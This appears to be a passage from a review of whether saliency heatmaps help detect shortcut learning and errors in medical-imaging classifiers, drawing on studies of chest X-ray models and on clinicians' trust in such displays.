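The team also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers generally assigned the altered images to the new class, so the changes included most of what the classifiers relied on.

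DeGrave and colleagues then edited X-rays to test the suspected cues directly. In one pair of images, they swapped the markers. The marker from the positive X-ray multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative one by about a million (a log-odds increase of 13.85). The marker from the negative X-ray divided the odds for the positive one by about 280. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. In another image, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive X-rays, and the odds rose about 700-fold.

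This is good evidence that heatmaps can help find a shortcut. The training data and the external test gave reason to suspect one, the heatmaps and generated images suggested specific cues, and the edits confirmed them. The heatmaps often highlighted the shoulder region, which few people would otherwise have thought to check.

Heatmaps could in principle also reveal shortcuts that an external test misses. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both of their datasets, so a model could rely on positioning and still do well at the other hospitals. Zech and colleagues raise the same concern about chest tubes. Because hospitals everywhere use them, a model that relies on tubes may perform well in every external test and then miss a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in an emergency patient who doesn't have a tube yet.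 In practice, however, DeGrave and colleagues report that researchers discovered pneumothorax models' reliance on chest tubes by using subgroup analysis, which measures performance separately for different groups of patients.

Several teams that built COVID-19 detectors had published their own heatmaps, but only one to three each. DeGrave considers such a brief check unlikely to uncover errors. Janizek made the same point in a 2021 news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, saying that a system may appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems become clear only when many are examined.

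### Cues without a clear location

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists had generally thought almost impossible. On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99. These networks were trained to predict race, so the result doesn't show that diagnostic models use it. But a diagnostic model could use race as a shortcut if race and disease were linked in its training data.

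The team tested several possible explanations, but none of these factors predicted race nearly as well as the images did. The AUROC was at most 0.55 for body-mass index alone, at most 0.61 for the patients' disease labels, and 0.61 for breast density combined with age.

Heatmaps didn't explain the result either. Gichoya and colleagues call them "non-contributory" because no region consistently drove the predictions. When the team covered the regions the heatmaps marked, the AUROC fell but was still at least 0.67. A network given only one ninth of the image usually did almost as well as one given all of it. Networks even succeeded on X-rays filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

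These experiments suggest that the information is spread throughout the image. If so, a faithful heatmap would be spread out too, and the lack of a highlighted region would not be an error. But an auditor still couldn't tell from the heatmap what the network had detected.

Heatmaps can sometimes help trace the cues a network uses to predict race. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* studied networks that predicted race from MRI scans of the heart, and reports that Grad-CAM maps were most active outside the heart, in the fat under the skin and in image artefacts. Experiments supported this, as the networks remained accurate after the researchers removed the heart from the images and did worse on images cropped tightly around it. However, the maps showed only that the fat mattered, not which property of it the network had used.

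Some cues have no location, such as the sharpness or contrast of the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to find them without heatmaps. The researchers trained a separate network to respond to each suspected cue and checked whether it could tell the positive images in a COVID-19 dataset from the negative ones. If it could, the cue was available as a shortcut. They found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection compiled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

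### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

In these cases, nobody knew in advance everything the model had learned. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore planted the shortcuts themselves. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class, such as hands of children before puberty.

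They then tested whether each network had learned to rely on the cue by adding it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counting how often its answer switched to the class linked with the cue. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time and sound if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue and class.

The heatmaps were scored with SSIM, the similarity measure that Arun and colleagues applied to chest X-rays. For a faulty network given a tagged image, the ideal heatmap marks only the tag. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were as follows.

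| Comparison | Input gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, against the same map | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Faulty against sound network, both on untagged images | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on the tag and examines tagged images would probably see the tag highlighted. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not use it, so an auditor could reject a sound model. On the dog photographs, the input-gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71).

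The comparison on untagged images represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and never sees an image containing it. The maps can't mark a missing tag, so the auditor could only notice something else odd about them. Guided backpropagation gave almost no such warning, since its maps for the two networks were very similar. The other methods' maps differed considerably, but that would not help much, because an auditor rarely has a sound version of the same model for comparison, and Arun and colleagues found differences of this size between networks that had simply been trained twice.

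This scenario is harsher than a typical audit, because anyone who looked through images from every class would soon find the tag. The blurred background is a more realistic worry, and all the methods struggled to reveal it even when the researchers knew it was there.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For the faulty model, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not participants had received a warning about possible false cues. The heatmaps seem to have raised some doubt, but they left people undecided about a model they should have rejected.

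Only the group that had received the warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output, so it can test for a hospital tag only if someone thinks to do so. The participants judged photographs of dogs, so the result may not hold for radiologists, who might recognise an irrelevant marker on an X-ray more easily or be so used to markers that they ignore them.

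*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this conclusion. It proposes a different way to measure whether an explanation can reveal an unknown cue and argues that some explanation methods may be effective.

### What makes a shortcut easier to find

Heatmaps helped to identify cues that were visible objects or regions, such as a metal token or the patient's shoulders, but did little to reveal cues spread across the image. Visible cues are also easier to interpret. A doctor can recognise that a token has nothing to do with pneumonia, whereas a highlighted patch of lung could reflect disease, contrast or the patient's race.

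An auditor who suspects a particular cue knows which images to examine and what to look for in them. But an auditor who expects to find a marker may well find one even if the model doesn't use it, since Adebayo and colleagues' maps highlighted the tag even for networks that ignored it. Without the marker swaps in the COVID-19 study, the highlighted markers could have been a false alarm.

Looking at many heatmaps together makes reviewers less likely to be misled by a few attractive or odd examples. It may also mean they don't need to suspect a particular shortcut in advance. One earlier method, which Achara and colleagues describe in a 2025 paper discussed below, groups similar heatmaps automatically and has uncovered recurring shortcuts that nobody had specified beforehand. A person still has to look at each group and judge whether the highlighted feature is relevant.

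A heatmap that highlights the wrong region doesn't prove that the region caused poor performance elsewhere. The cause may simply be a badly placed threshold, as with the oedema cases that Chapagai and colleagues' network missed. DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for their models' decline. The gap in performance between hospitals persisted when they used simpler networks and when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

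Some evidence suggests that models that attend to the disease perform better on images from other sources. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) compared a CheXNet classifier with CheXDet, a model designed to attend to lesions. Their performance was mostly similar on images from the original source, but CheXDet did better on external ones. But CheXDet was also trained on more detailed annotations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attending to lesions.

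### Comparing heatmaps across models

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) replaced the inspection of individual heatmaps with a statistical test called OSCAR. It compares three models. The first is the model under audit. The second learns the same diagnosis from data in which a sensitive attribute, such as sex, is balanced between sick and healthy patients. The third learns to predict the attribute itself.

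OSCAR divides every heatmap into the same regions and ranks the regions by importance. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images, which gives each model a single ranking. If the audited model relies on sex, its ranking should resemble the sex model's even after accounting for its resemblance to the balanced model's.

A made-up example with four regions shows how this works, where 1 is the most important.

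| Region | Balanced model | Sex model | Audited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right lung base | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Left lung base | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Breast shadow | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper chest | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Write $r_{AS}$ for the correlation between the audited model's ranking and the sex model's, $r_{AB}$ for that between the audited and balanced models, and $r_{SB}$ for that between the sex and balanced models. Here they are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.6. The partial correlation, which removes what the balanced model accounts for, is

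$$\frac{r_{AS} - r_{AB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}} = \frac{0.4 + 0.24}{\sqrt{0.84 \times 0.64}} \approx 0.87.$$

The audited model differs from the balanced model largely in the direction of the sex model, although the audited and sex models look only moderately similar at first. Most of this difference comes from the breast shadow.

In the main chest X-ray experiment, Achara and colleagues created an extreme shortcut. Fluid around the lungs appeared in 4,975 of 5,000 training images from women, but in only 25 of 5,000 from men. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, and it fell towards zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced. The regions involved were spread over much of the image, possibly because breast tissue casts a broad shadow. OSCAR therefore clearly detected a cue that would be hard to spot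 in any single heatmap.

OSCAR can work without a visible, localised cue, but someone must suspect a specific attribute in advance and have it recorded for every patient. The auditor also needs enough data to train a balanced model, and the images must line up so that each region covers the same anatomy. The heatmaps must reflect what the models computed, and Achara and colleagues acknowledge that poor heatmaps would undermine the result.

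With those labels available, an auditor can also detect the problem without heatmaps. On a balanced test set, one of the faulty X-ray models was right only 26 per cent of the time in the worst of the groups defined by sex and diagnosis. OSCAR adds information about where the cue lies, but this did little to help repair the X-ray models. Reducing the influence of the regions linked to sex raised accuracy in the worst group from 26 to 30 per cent for one network and lowered it from 35 to 33 per cent for the other. The same repair worked far better on photographs of faces, where it raised accuracy in the worst group from 21 to 75 per cent for one network.

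Changing how the model is trained may be a more effective repair. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) got their best results by both rebalancing the data and training the network to separate information about the disease from information about the confounding attribute. This also requires the developer to identify the attribute first.

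### Shortcuts in marketed devices

The pneumonia and COVID-19 networks that heatmaps helped to expose were research models. At least one of the published designs that DeGrave and colleagues studied, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but according to the Allen School it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought such models were rarely or never used clinically, partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

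DeGrave describes a skin-cancer system that had European approval but relied in part on gentian violet, the purple ink that surgeons use to mark skin. Investigators discovered this shortcut by comparing the system's outputs before and after they applied the ink, not by examining a heatmap.

The ink test is more practical than gradient-based heatmaps for anyone outside the company. Those heatmaps require access to the inside of the network, which a hospital that buys a device usually will not have. To test for an ink or marker shortcut, the hospital only needs to run the device on the same patient's images with and without the cue, although it has to think of the cue first.

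## Can a heatmap show that a particular prediction is wrong?

In the largest direct test, on chest X-rays from three sites, Chapagai and colleagues found almost no difference in plausibility between the heatmaps for wrong and correct predictions. The software's own confidence was a better guide to its errors. This weakens the usual argument for showing clinicians a heatmap, which is that it works as a safeguard. If the software flags pneumonia but the hot spot lies over the patient's shoulder, the radiologist can disregard the flag, but this only works if wrong predictions tend to have less plausible maps than correct ones.

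### Evidence from selected examples

Papers that introduce a classifier often print a few heatmaps of its mistakes, and some of these seem to suggest that a heatmap can reveal an error. *Ulcerative Colitis, LAIR1 and TOX2 Expression, and Colorectal Cancer*, a study of tissue images, attributes most of its network's few errors to unsuitable images or to the network focusing on the wrong region. In *Structured MOAKS-based MRI features for predicting medial joint space narrowing progression*, a study of knee osteoarthritis, the maps for two correct predictions were hottest near the centre of the joint, and those for two errors were hottest nearer the edge. But the paper shows only those four cases and presents them only as a rough check.

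We can't tell from a handful of errors how often correct predictions also have odd maps. In *PulmoX-Net*, by contrast, clinicians reviewed 100 chest X-ray heatmaps, all from correctly classified images, and found that 95 per cent matched the expected abnormality at least partly. Maps of wrong predictions might have matched just as often.

The evidence is less encouraging in studies that show heatmaps for both correct and wrong predictions. *MRI-based Alzheimer's disease prediction via distilling the knowledge in multi-modal data* (2021) reports that maps of wrong predictions were more diffuse than maps of correct ones. Yet when the network wrongly predicted that a patient would decline, the map resembled those of patients whose decline it had predicted correctly.

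### A test at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH hospital. They tested both on 21,834 other X-rays from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each possible finding on each X-ray. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings they flagged were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so a safeguard would have had many errors to catch.

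They measured plausibility with a ratio they call anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution that falls inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}.$$

Suppose the chest covers half of an X-ray and contains 80 per cent of the attribution. Then the enrichment $E$ is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. An evenly spread map would score 1, and a map that mostly marked a metal token in the corner, with 20 per cent of its attribution in the chest, would score 0.4. Dividing by the chest's share of the image corrects for differences in how hospitals frame X-rays. If the chest covers 80 per cent of a tightly cropped X-ray, an evenly spread map puts 80 per cent of its attribution there, but its enrichment is still 1.

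Enrichment is a crude measure, because a map that highlights the healthy lung scores as well as one that highlights the collapsed lung. However, it can be used to compare correct flags with wrong ones. The overlap and hit rates used to test location can't do this, because a false positive has no lesion for a radiologist to outline. Software can also calculate enrichment for a new patient without knowing the diagnosis.

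### Maps of correct and wrong flags

For the convolutional network, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong flags. Fewer than 3 per cent of its flags had an enrichment below 1. Since at least 47 per cent of flags were wrong, a radiologist who rejected every flag with an enrichment below 1 would have caught at most about 6 per cent of the errors.

The transformer's Grad-CAM maps had the opposite fault. Between 21 and 51 per cent of its flags scored below 1, so the same rule would have raised frequent alarms. The maps of correct flags also looked almost as odd as those of wrong ones.

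The team compared enrichment with confidence using AUROC, which here is the probability that a random correct flag scores higher than a random wrong one. Their main confidence measure was the margin, how far the network's score lies above the threshold for a flag. They also built an error detector from the margin and a second confidence measure, the change in the network's output when the X-ray is mirrored. They fitted this detector on half of the NIH test patients and checked whether adding enrichment improved it.

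| Network and site | AUROC of enrichment | AUROC of margin | Change in the detector's AUROC from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

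The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. This is a stronger result than just failing to find an effect, because it limits how large a missed effect could be.

In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of the convolutional network's flags were false. Keeping the half with the largest margins reduced that to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50.3 per cent. At NIH, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

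### A relation that reversed between hospitals

In Hanoi, enrichment carried some information about the convolutional network's flags, but adding it to the error detector made the detector worse. Among NIH flags of similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector had learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right. LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction, so the problem wasn't specific to Grad-CAM. Refitting the detector on Hanoi's labels corrected the direction, but the resulting gain of 0.009 was too small to distinguish from zero.

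Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. Maps for an enlarged heart are typically more concentrated on the chest (median 1.94 at NIH) than maps for infiltration (median 1.44), a loose term for hazy areas in the lung. In Hanoi, the network flagged infiltration on 195 X-rays but only 58 had it, so at least 70 per cent of those flags were wrong.

An invented example shows how this can reverse the overall relation. Suppose a network makes 100 heart flags and 100 infiltration flags. Every heart map has higher enrichment than every infiltration map, but enrichment does not help separate right from wrong flags for the same finding. At one hospital, 40 of the heart flags and 60 of the infiltration flags are right, which gives enrichment an AUROC of 0.40. At another, 80 of the heart flags and 20 of the infiltration flags are right, and the AUROC is 0.80. The real data were similar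 in that enrichment was of little help within single findings, where the median AUROC was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

### Missed findings

Enrichment is more informative when the software misses a disease, but it shifts in the opposite direction to the one that would make the safeguard work. The convolutional network's maps were more concentrated on the chest when it had missed a finding than when it had correctly found nothing. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses, in which the disease produced evidence in a sensible place but not enough to cross the threshold. The margin already captures most of this information, since a near miss has a score just below the threshold.

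When the detector was fitted at NIH, adding enrichment again made almost no difference. After the team refitted it with labels from each site, adding enrichment raised its AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. These are the study's only clear gains from heatmaps. They come from an exploratory analysis, and a hospital would need labelled local cases to get them. Chapagai and colleagues think such cases would be better used to re-tune the thresholds.

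### Why wrong flags have sensible maps

Chapagai and colleagues propose that confident false positives arise from image features that the network scores as strong evidence of disease, and that these features usually lie in the chest, as they do in true positives. For example, a skin fold can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. If the network classifies the fold as a pneumothorax, the heatmap's hot spot will fall on the fold, roughly where a real pneumothorax might be.

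Among flags, enrichment was almost uncorrelated with the margin, so the location was new information even though the class activation map only rearranges the evidence behind the score. Enrichment failed because the location was only weakly related to whether the flag was correct.

Other studies show the same pattern. *Automated artifact detection in abbreviated dynamic contrast-enhanced (DCE) MRI-derived maximum intensity projections* describes a network that detects image artefacts in breast scans. When it raised a false alarm, the heatmap centred on areas that looked blurred or were very bright. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, examined three networks on the Hanoi collection and found that when a network named the wrong disease, its map often highlighted a real abnormality. In those cases, a radiologist checking only the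 location would have no reason to object. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) reports that heatmaps of everyday photographs also often highlight the main object, whether or not the classifier has named it correctly. People judging the hardest and easiest images did better when they saw similar training images instead of heatmaps, because these images could show that the predicted label didn't fit.

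If a model relies on a shortcut outside the chest, such as a hospital's marker on the image, its heatmaps would look wrong. But if it uses the marker for every patient, the heatmap will highlight the marker even when the model flags a patient correctly. Readers then have reason to distrust the model, but they can't use the heatmap to tell which of its predictions are wrong.

A misplaced heatmap can mislead even when it is used to judge a whole model. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks on pneumonia X-rays in which the direction of the X-ray beam predicted the label, then tested them on images where that link was reversed. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.20, far below chance. Training it to respond in the same way when the pixels outside the diseased area were shuffled raised the AUROC to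 0.68, even though the overlap between its integrated gradients maps and the disease fell from 0.05 to 0.02.

### What the test could have missed

Some of the "wrong" flags at NIH are probably real findings missing from the labels, so their maps would look plausible. These omissions can't explain the result at Stanford, where panels of radiologists supplied the labels and enrichment was still no better than chance for either network.

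A more serious limitation is that enrichment only tests whether the attribution lies in the chest. A radiologist can also see that the highlighted tissue is healthy, or that the hot spot is at the top of the lung when the software has flagged fluid at the bottom. Chapagai and colleagues ran no reader study, so they can't say how often radiologists would notice such problems. They also suggest that other statistics, such as disagreement between Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, might work better.

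*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), the comparison with radiologists described earlier, found that Grad-CAM located disease more accurately when the model was more confident. This gives the safeguard only limited support. Location can be scored only on images that contain the disease, so the correlation doesn't cover false positives. And if accurate maps mostly accompany high confidence, a clinician could look at the confidence instead.

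### How reliable is confidence?

Confidence was the better signal in this study, but still a weak one. An AUROC between 0.61 and 0.69 means that a wrong flag gets a higher confidence score than a correct one about a third of the time. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of false flags by 6 to 14 percentage points, but it would also discard many correct ones.

More elaborate measures of confidence have not helped much. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine measures on six medical image datasets, and none consistently beat the simplest, the probability that the network assigns to its own answer. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* found the same measure the best overall.

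*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) extended the comparison to images from new hospitals, altered images and unfamiliar types of lesion. Averaging the simple measure over several runs, each with random parts of the network switched off, helped slightly. But no method reliably prevented silent failures, which are wrong predictions made with high confidence. One method performed best on skin images from one clinic but fell short on images from another, so error signals other than heatmaps can also fail when used at a different hospital.

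Confidence that a model states in words may be even less useful. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images and answer in text, by having them read brain MRI scans and rate their confidence. The confidence of one model, Gemma-4-12B, depended on which answer it gave, not on whether the answer was right. It averaged 0.969 when the model correctly reported a finding and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one.

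### Combining explanations with confidence

A few studies report some benefit from using both explanation quality and confidence. Chapagai and colleagues cite Ademola and Bodhani (2026), who combined the two to decide when software should defer to a human, and describe the gains as marginal. That study used a single dataset, so it could not have shown a reversal like the one between NIH and Hanoi.

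Unlike an ordinary heatmap, the method in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) shows which inputs made the model uncertain. In the paper's user study, medical experts' trust followed the model's reliability more closely with these explanations than with uncertainty scores alone.

Explanations may catch more errors if they can contradict the prediction. A Grad-CAM map for pneumonia shows only the evidence in favour of pneumonia. *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models* (2020) describes classifiers trained to predict descriptive attributes as well as a class, with a case rejected when the two conflict. For one model, this raised accuracy on the remaining cases from 92.3 to 98.1 per cent. Across the models tested, between 10 and 15 per cent of cases were rejected. Rejecting the least confident cases would also raise accuracy, so the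 gain doesn't prove that attributes are a better signal than confidence.

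## How do clinicians use heatmaps, and do they trust them?

Clinicians who have worked with heatmaps mostly say they use them to decide where to look again. Many doubt the heatmaps, and their trust in the software seems to depend more on how often it has been right than on the heatmaps. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and small experiments, because few researchers have watched clinicians use heatmaps with real patients.

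### Where the heatmap appears

In January 2025, a public clinic in Singapore began running all its chest X-rays through Lunit INSIGHT CXR. Kuang, Fong and colleagues interviewed 20 of the clinic's doctors for *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (2026). If the software finds nothing abnormal, the doctor can act before a radiologist has reported on the image. If it finds an abnormality, a radiologist reports on the image the same day. The heatmap appears beside a table of findings in the viewer the doctors already use, whereas Lunit's US triage product displays only a flag.

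*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used chest X-ray software daily for about four years. Several said they read the original image and form a preliminary diagnosis before consulting the software, then return to the image to compare. Many wanted to switch the heatmap on and off over the original. One disliked getting a separate heatmap for every tiny finding, and another wanted each hot region in a combined map labeled with its finding.

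A clinician who sees the heatmap before reading the image may no longer form an independent opinion. Experimenters can require clinicians to read the image first. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax on supine chest*, six intensive-care doctors had to record their own diagnosis of each X-ray before the heatmap appeared. In a clinic, the order may depend on the display settings and the clinician's habits.

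Reading the scan before seeing the software's results also conflicts with radiologists' wish for speed. For *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Most wanted the results instantly or already on screen while they read the scan. A heatmap already on screen saves a click but is hard to ignore.

### When the clinician and the software disagree

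The most detailed account of disagreement between radiologists and AI comes from a hospital that didn't use heatmaps. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months in a large US teaching hospital, studying 40 radiologists and documenting over 1,000 cases. One tool drew circles on lung CT scans, another placed shapes on mammograms, and a third estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray and displayed only the result. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the output, and in all three departments they disagreed with it in most of the cases observed.

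The lung radiologists usually investigated the marked spot by zooming in, scrolling through the neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and checking earlier scans. One radiologist examined three marks on areas he had not flagged, rejected one and accepted the other two. The breast radiologists mostly glanced at the marks and dismissed them, often because they had already judged the tissue harmless. The bone-age radiologists compared the X-ray with the same reference images again and rarely changed their estimate.

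Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the departments differed in how much the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could consult. The breast radiologists spent less than three minutes on an average case. The lung radiologists could examine a marked spot in many slices and at several contrast settings, while the bone-age radiologists had a single X-ray.

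Heatmaps might not have changed much in the lung and breast departments. Their tools already showed locations, but the radiologists still complained that they couldn't tell why the software had marked one spot and not another that looked the same. A heatmap would have given them another location without explaining the choice. It could have added new information in the bone-age department, where radiologists wondered whether the software was relying on the wrist bones, in which case they might have disagreed with it. A method for producing saliency maps existed for that software, but the hospital had not installed it. A faithful map could have shown whether the software relied on the wrist, but not whether its estimate was correct.

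### Three measures of trust

Calibrated trust is reliance on a system that rises and falls with how often the system is right. Suppose software raises 100 flags, 60 right and 40 wrong. A radiologist who accepts 54 of the right flags and 36 of the wrong ones accepts 90 per cent of each, so their reliance is high but doesn't distinguish right flags from wrong ones. A colleague who accepts 54 of the right flags and only 8 of the wrong ones has much better calibrated trust. To measure calibration, a researcher has to know which flags were right and what the reader did with each one.

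Many studies measure something easier, so it helps to distinguish three measures. Stated trust is how much clinicians say they trust a system. Willingness to use a tool is whether they would adopt it or keep using it. Following its advice means changing or keeping a decision because of the tool's output.

Clinicians may be willing to use a tool for reasons unrelated to its explanations. Many of the Singapore doctors accepted the software because their institution had endorsed it and a radiologist would still check every X-ray. Several would not have wanted to rely on it alone. Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed 18 radiologists. All of them named saving time as a key factor in whether they would use a tool, and 17 named accuracy and reliability as important for trust. Only half mentioned transparency, which included knowing who had built the system as well as how it reached its conclusions.

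A UK experiment found a gap between how much radiographers said they trusted AI software and whether they followed its advice. For *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) recruited 12 radiographers with extra training in writing diagnostic reports. Each read 18 sets of X-rays of the arm, hand or shoulder, then saw a Grad-CAM heatmap for each image and finally the software's classification of normal or abnormal. They rated their trust from 0 to 5 and said whether the software's feedback would change their diagnosis.

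Radiographers trusted the system more when its heatmap more closely matched the places they had marked (a rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). But their trust had almost no correlation with their willingness to change a diagnosis. Of the 216 answers about changing a diagnosis, 179 were "no", 35 were "maybe" and 2 were "yes".

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because so few answers were "yes". The radiographers' majority diagnosis matched the software's in 26 of the 30 sets, so they seldom had a reason to change their minds. Their answers were also only predictions of what they would do.

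The link between trust and agreement is more worrying because a reader who trusts software more when it agrees with them will trust it less when it has found something they missed, which is when it could help most. Rainey and colleagues had no independent diagnoses and used the participants' majority opinion as the reference, so they could not test whether trust was higher when the software was right.

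### What clinicians say about the maps

*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that distinguished diseased from healthy muscle on MRI scans with about 95 per cent accuracy in patients held out of training. Even so, of the seven radiologists who were shown its heatmaps for five images, five said they distrusted the model and the other two tended to distrust it. The radiologists complained of highlights outside the relevant muscle and called some maps "very broad and generic". None of the seven agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas.

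The radiologists' complaints about the maps were justified. On average, only about 30 per cent of a map's attribution lay inside the area a senior radiologist had outlined, with a range of 6 to 80 per cent across images. The maps also did badly on a fidelity test, since blurring the areas they ranked highest changed the network's output barely more than blurring the areas they ranked lowest. However, poor maps are not evidence that the diagnoses were wrong, and they may have lowered trust in an accurate model. No group saw the diagnoses without maps, so we can't tell how much of the distrust the maps caused.

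Surgeons also rated saliency maps poorly in a larger survey. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, asked 47 neurosurgeons about software that outlines important structures during pituitary surgery. The study compared five additions to the outlines.

| Addition to the outlines | Mean satisfaction, out of 5 |
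|---|---|
| Certainty map (colours show how sure the model is at each point) | 4.18 |
| Certainty score for each structure | 4.08 |
| Score for how closely the scene resembles the training images | 3.80 |
| Similar images from the training data | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 |

The saliency map scored lowest, but its score was above the middle of the scale and did not differ significantly from the two scores just above it. The surgeons did not rank the saliency map significantly higher than the plain outlines. The certainty map is also a coloured overlay, so the surgeons probably objected to what the saliency map's colours meant. One wrote that a saliency map shows where the model is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions".

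Khan and colleagues drew all five displays by hand on a single still image, so the ratings apply to the idea of each display, not to a working product. Some criticism may have been about the drawings rather than the ideas. For example, one surgeon objected that the saliency map concentrated on obvious anatomy instead of the dangerous areas nearby, but the researchers had chosen where to put the colour.

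Other studies found that explanations raised acceptance. The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher stated trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In one online experiment, pathologists saw which areas of an image had made a prediction more or less certain. About 70 per cent agreed that the explanations increased their trust, and about 10 per cent disagreed.

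The review also describes a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, who were more inclined to trust and adopt software if they found its results easier to understand. Both measures are opinions, and physicians who already liked the software may also have judged it more understandable. The survey therefore doesn't show that adding a heatmap would make sceptical physicians trust the software.

The results conflict partly because the clinicians answered different questions. The pathologists said whether an explanation had increased their trust, while the muscle radiologists judged specific heatmaps, which often marked the wrong area. A clinician could reasonably welcome explanations in general but reject most of the heatmaps they are shown.

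### The heatmap as a search aid

Clinicians who doubt a heatmap may still want it because it shows them where to look again. With only a label such as "nodule, 0.7", a radiologist has to search both lungs, but a hot spot narrows the search to one area. The radiologist can then decide from the tissue itself whether there is a nodule. One Thai radiologist said she rechecks a spot if the software flags something there that she hasn't seen, and another compared the process to a spot-the-difference game.

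A heatmap can be useful in this way without being a good explanation, because a hot spot can lead a radiologist to a real nodule even if the network based its score on something else. The hot spot has to be close to the disease, and false alarms have to be few enough to check. A detection mark can do the same job, as the circles did for the lung radiologists. In Arun and colleagues' tests, the trained locators did it better than any heatmap.

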